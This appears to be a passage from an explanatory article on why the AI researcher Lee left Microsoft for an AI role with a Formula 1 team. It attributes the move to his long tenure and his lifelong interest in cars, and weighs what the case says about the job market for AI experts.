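Lee's exit may need less explanation than the coverage suggests. He had spent more than two decades at Carnegie Mellon and then 16 years at Microsoft, and people do leave a company after that long. Kyriacou had also been at Microsoft for about 16 years when he left for Amazon.

The explanation with the most direct support is that Lee loves cars. GeekWire reported in a November 2025 profile that he had always wanted to combine this interest with his job. He had already begun to do so in a small way when he converted a replica 1955 Porsche to electric power and asked an early OpenAI model to help with the engineering. He called cars "a great laboratory" for studying action models, which are AI systems that choose the next step towards a goal. He also liked that work on a car comes to an end, whereas "software's never done".

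The profile also mentions that he would enjoy working on the side with a company that converts classic cars. Formula 1 is very different from restoring a Mustang, but he wanted a job that combined AI with cars before anyone is known to have offered him one. The childhood dream in Bishop's headline is compatible with Herrera's analysis of the job market, because Lee's wishes explain why he would accept the job, while Fortune's claim is about why Mercedes would offer it.

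His enthusiasm limits what other employers can learn from the case. Someone who has wanted to be a racer since he was young may accept a short contract and an unsettled title from a Formula 1 team but not from a bank. Fortune's claim would have much better support if AI experts of his rank were also leaving for banks, insurers and supermarket chains, which have to attract people with pay and the work itself.
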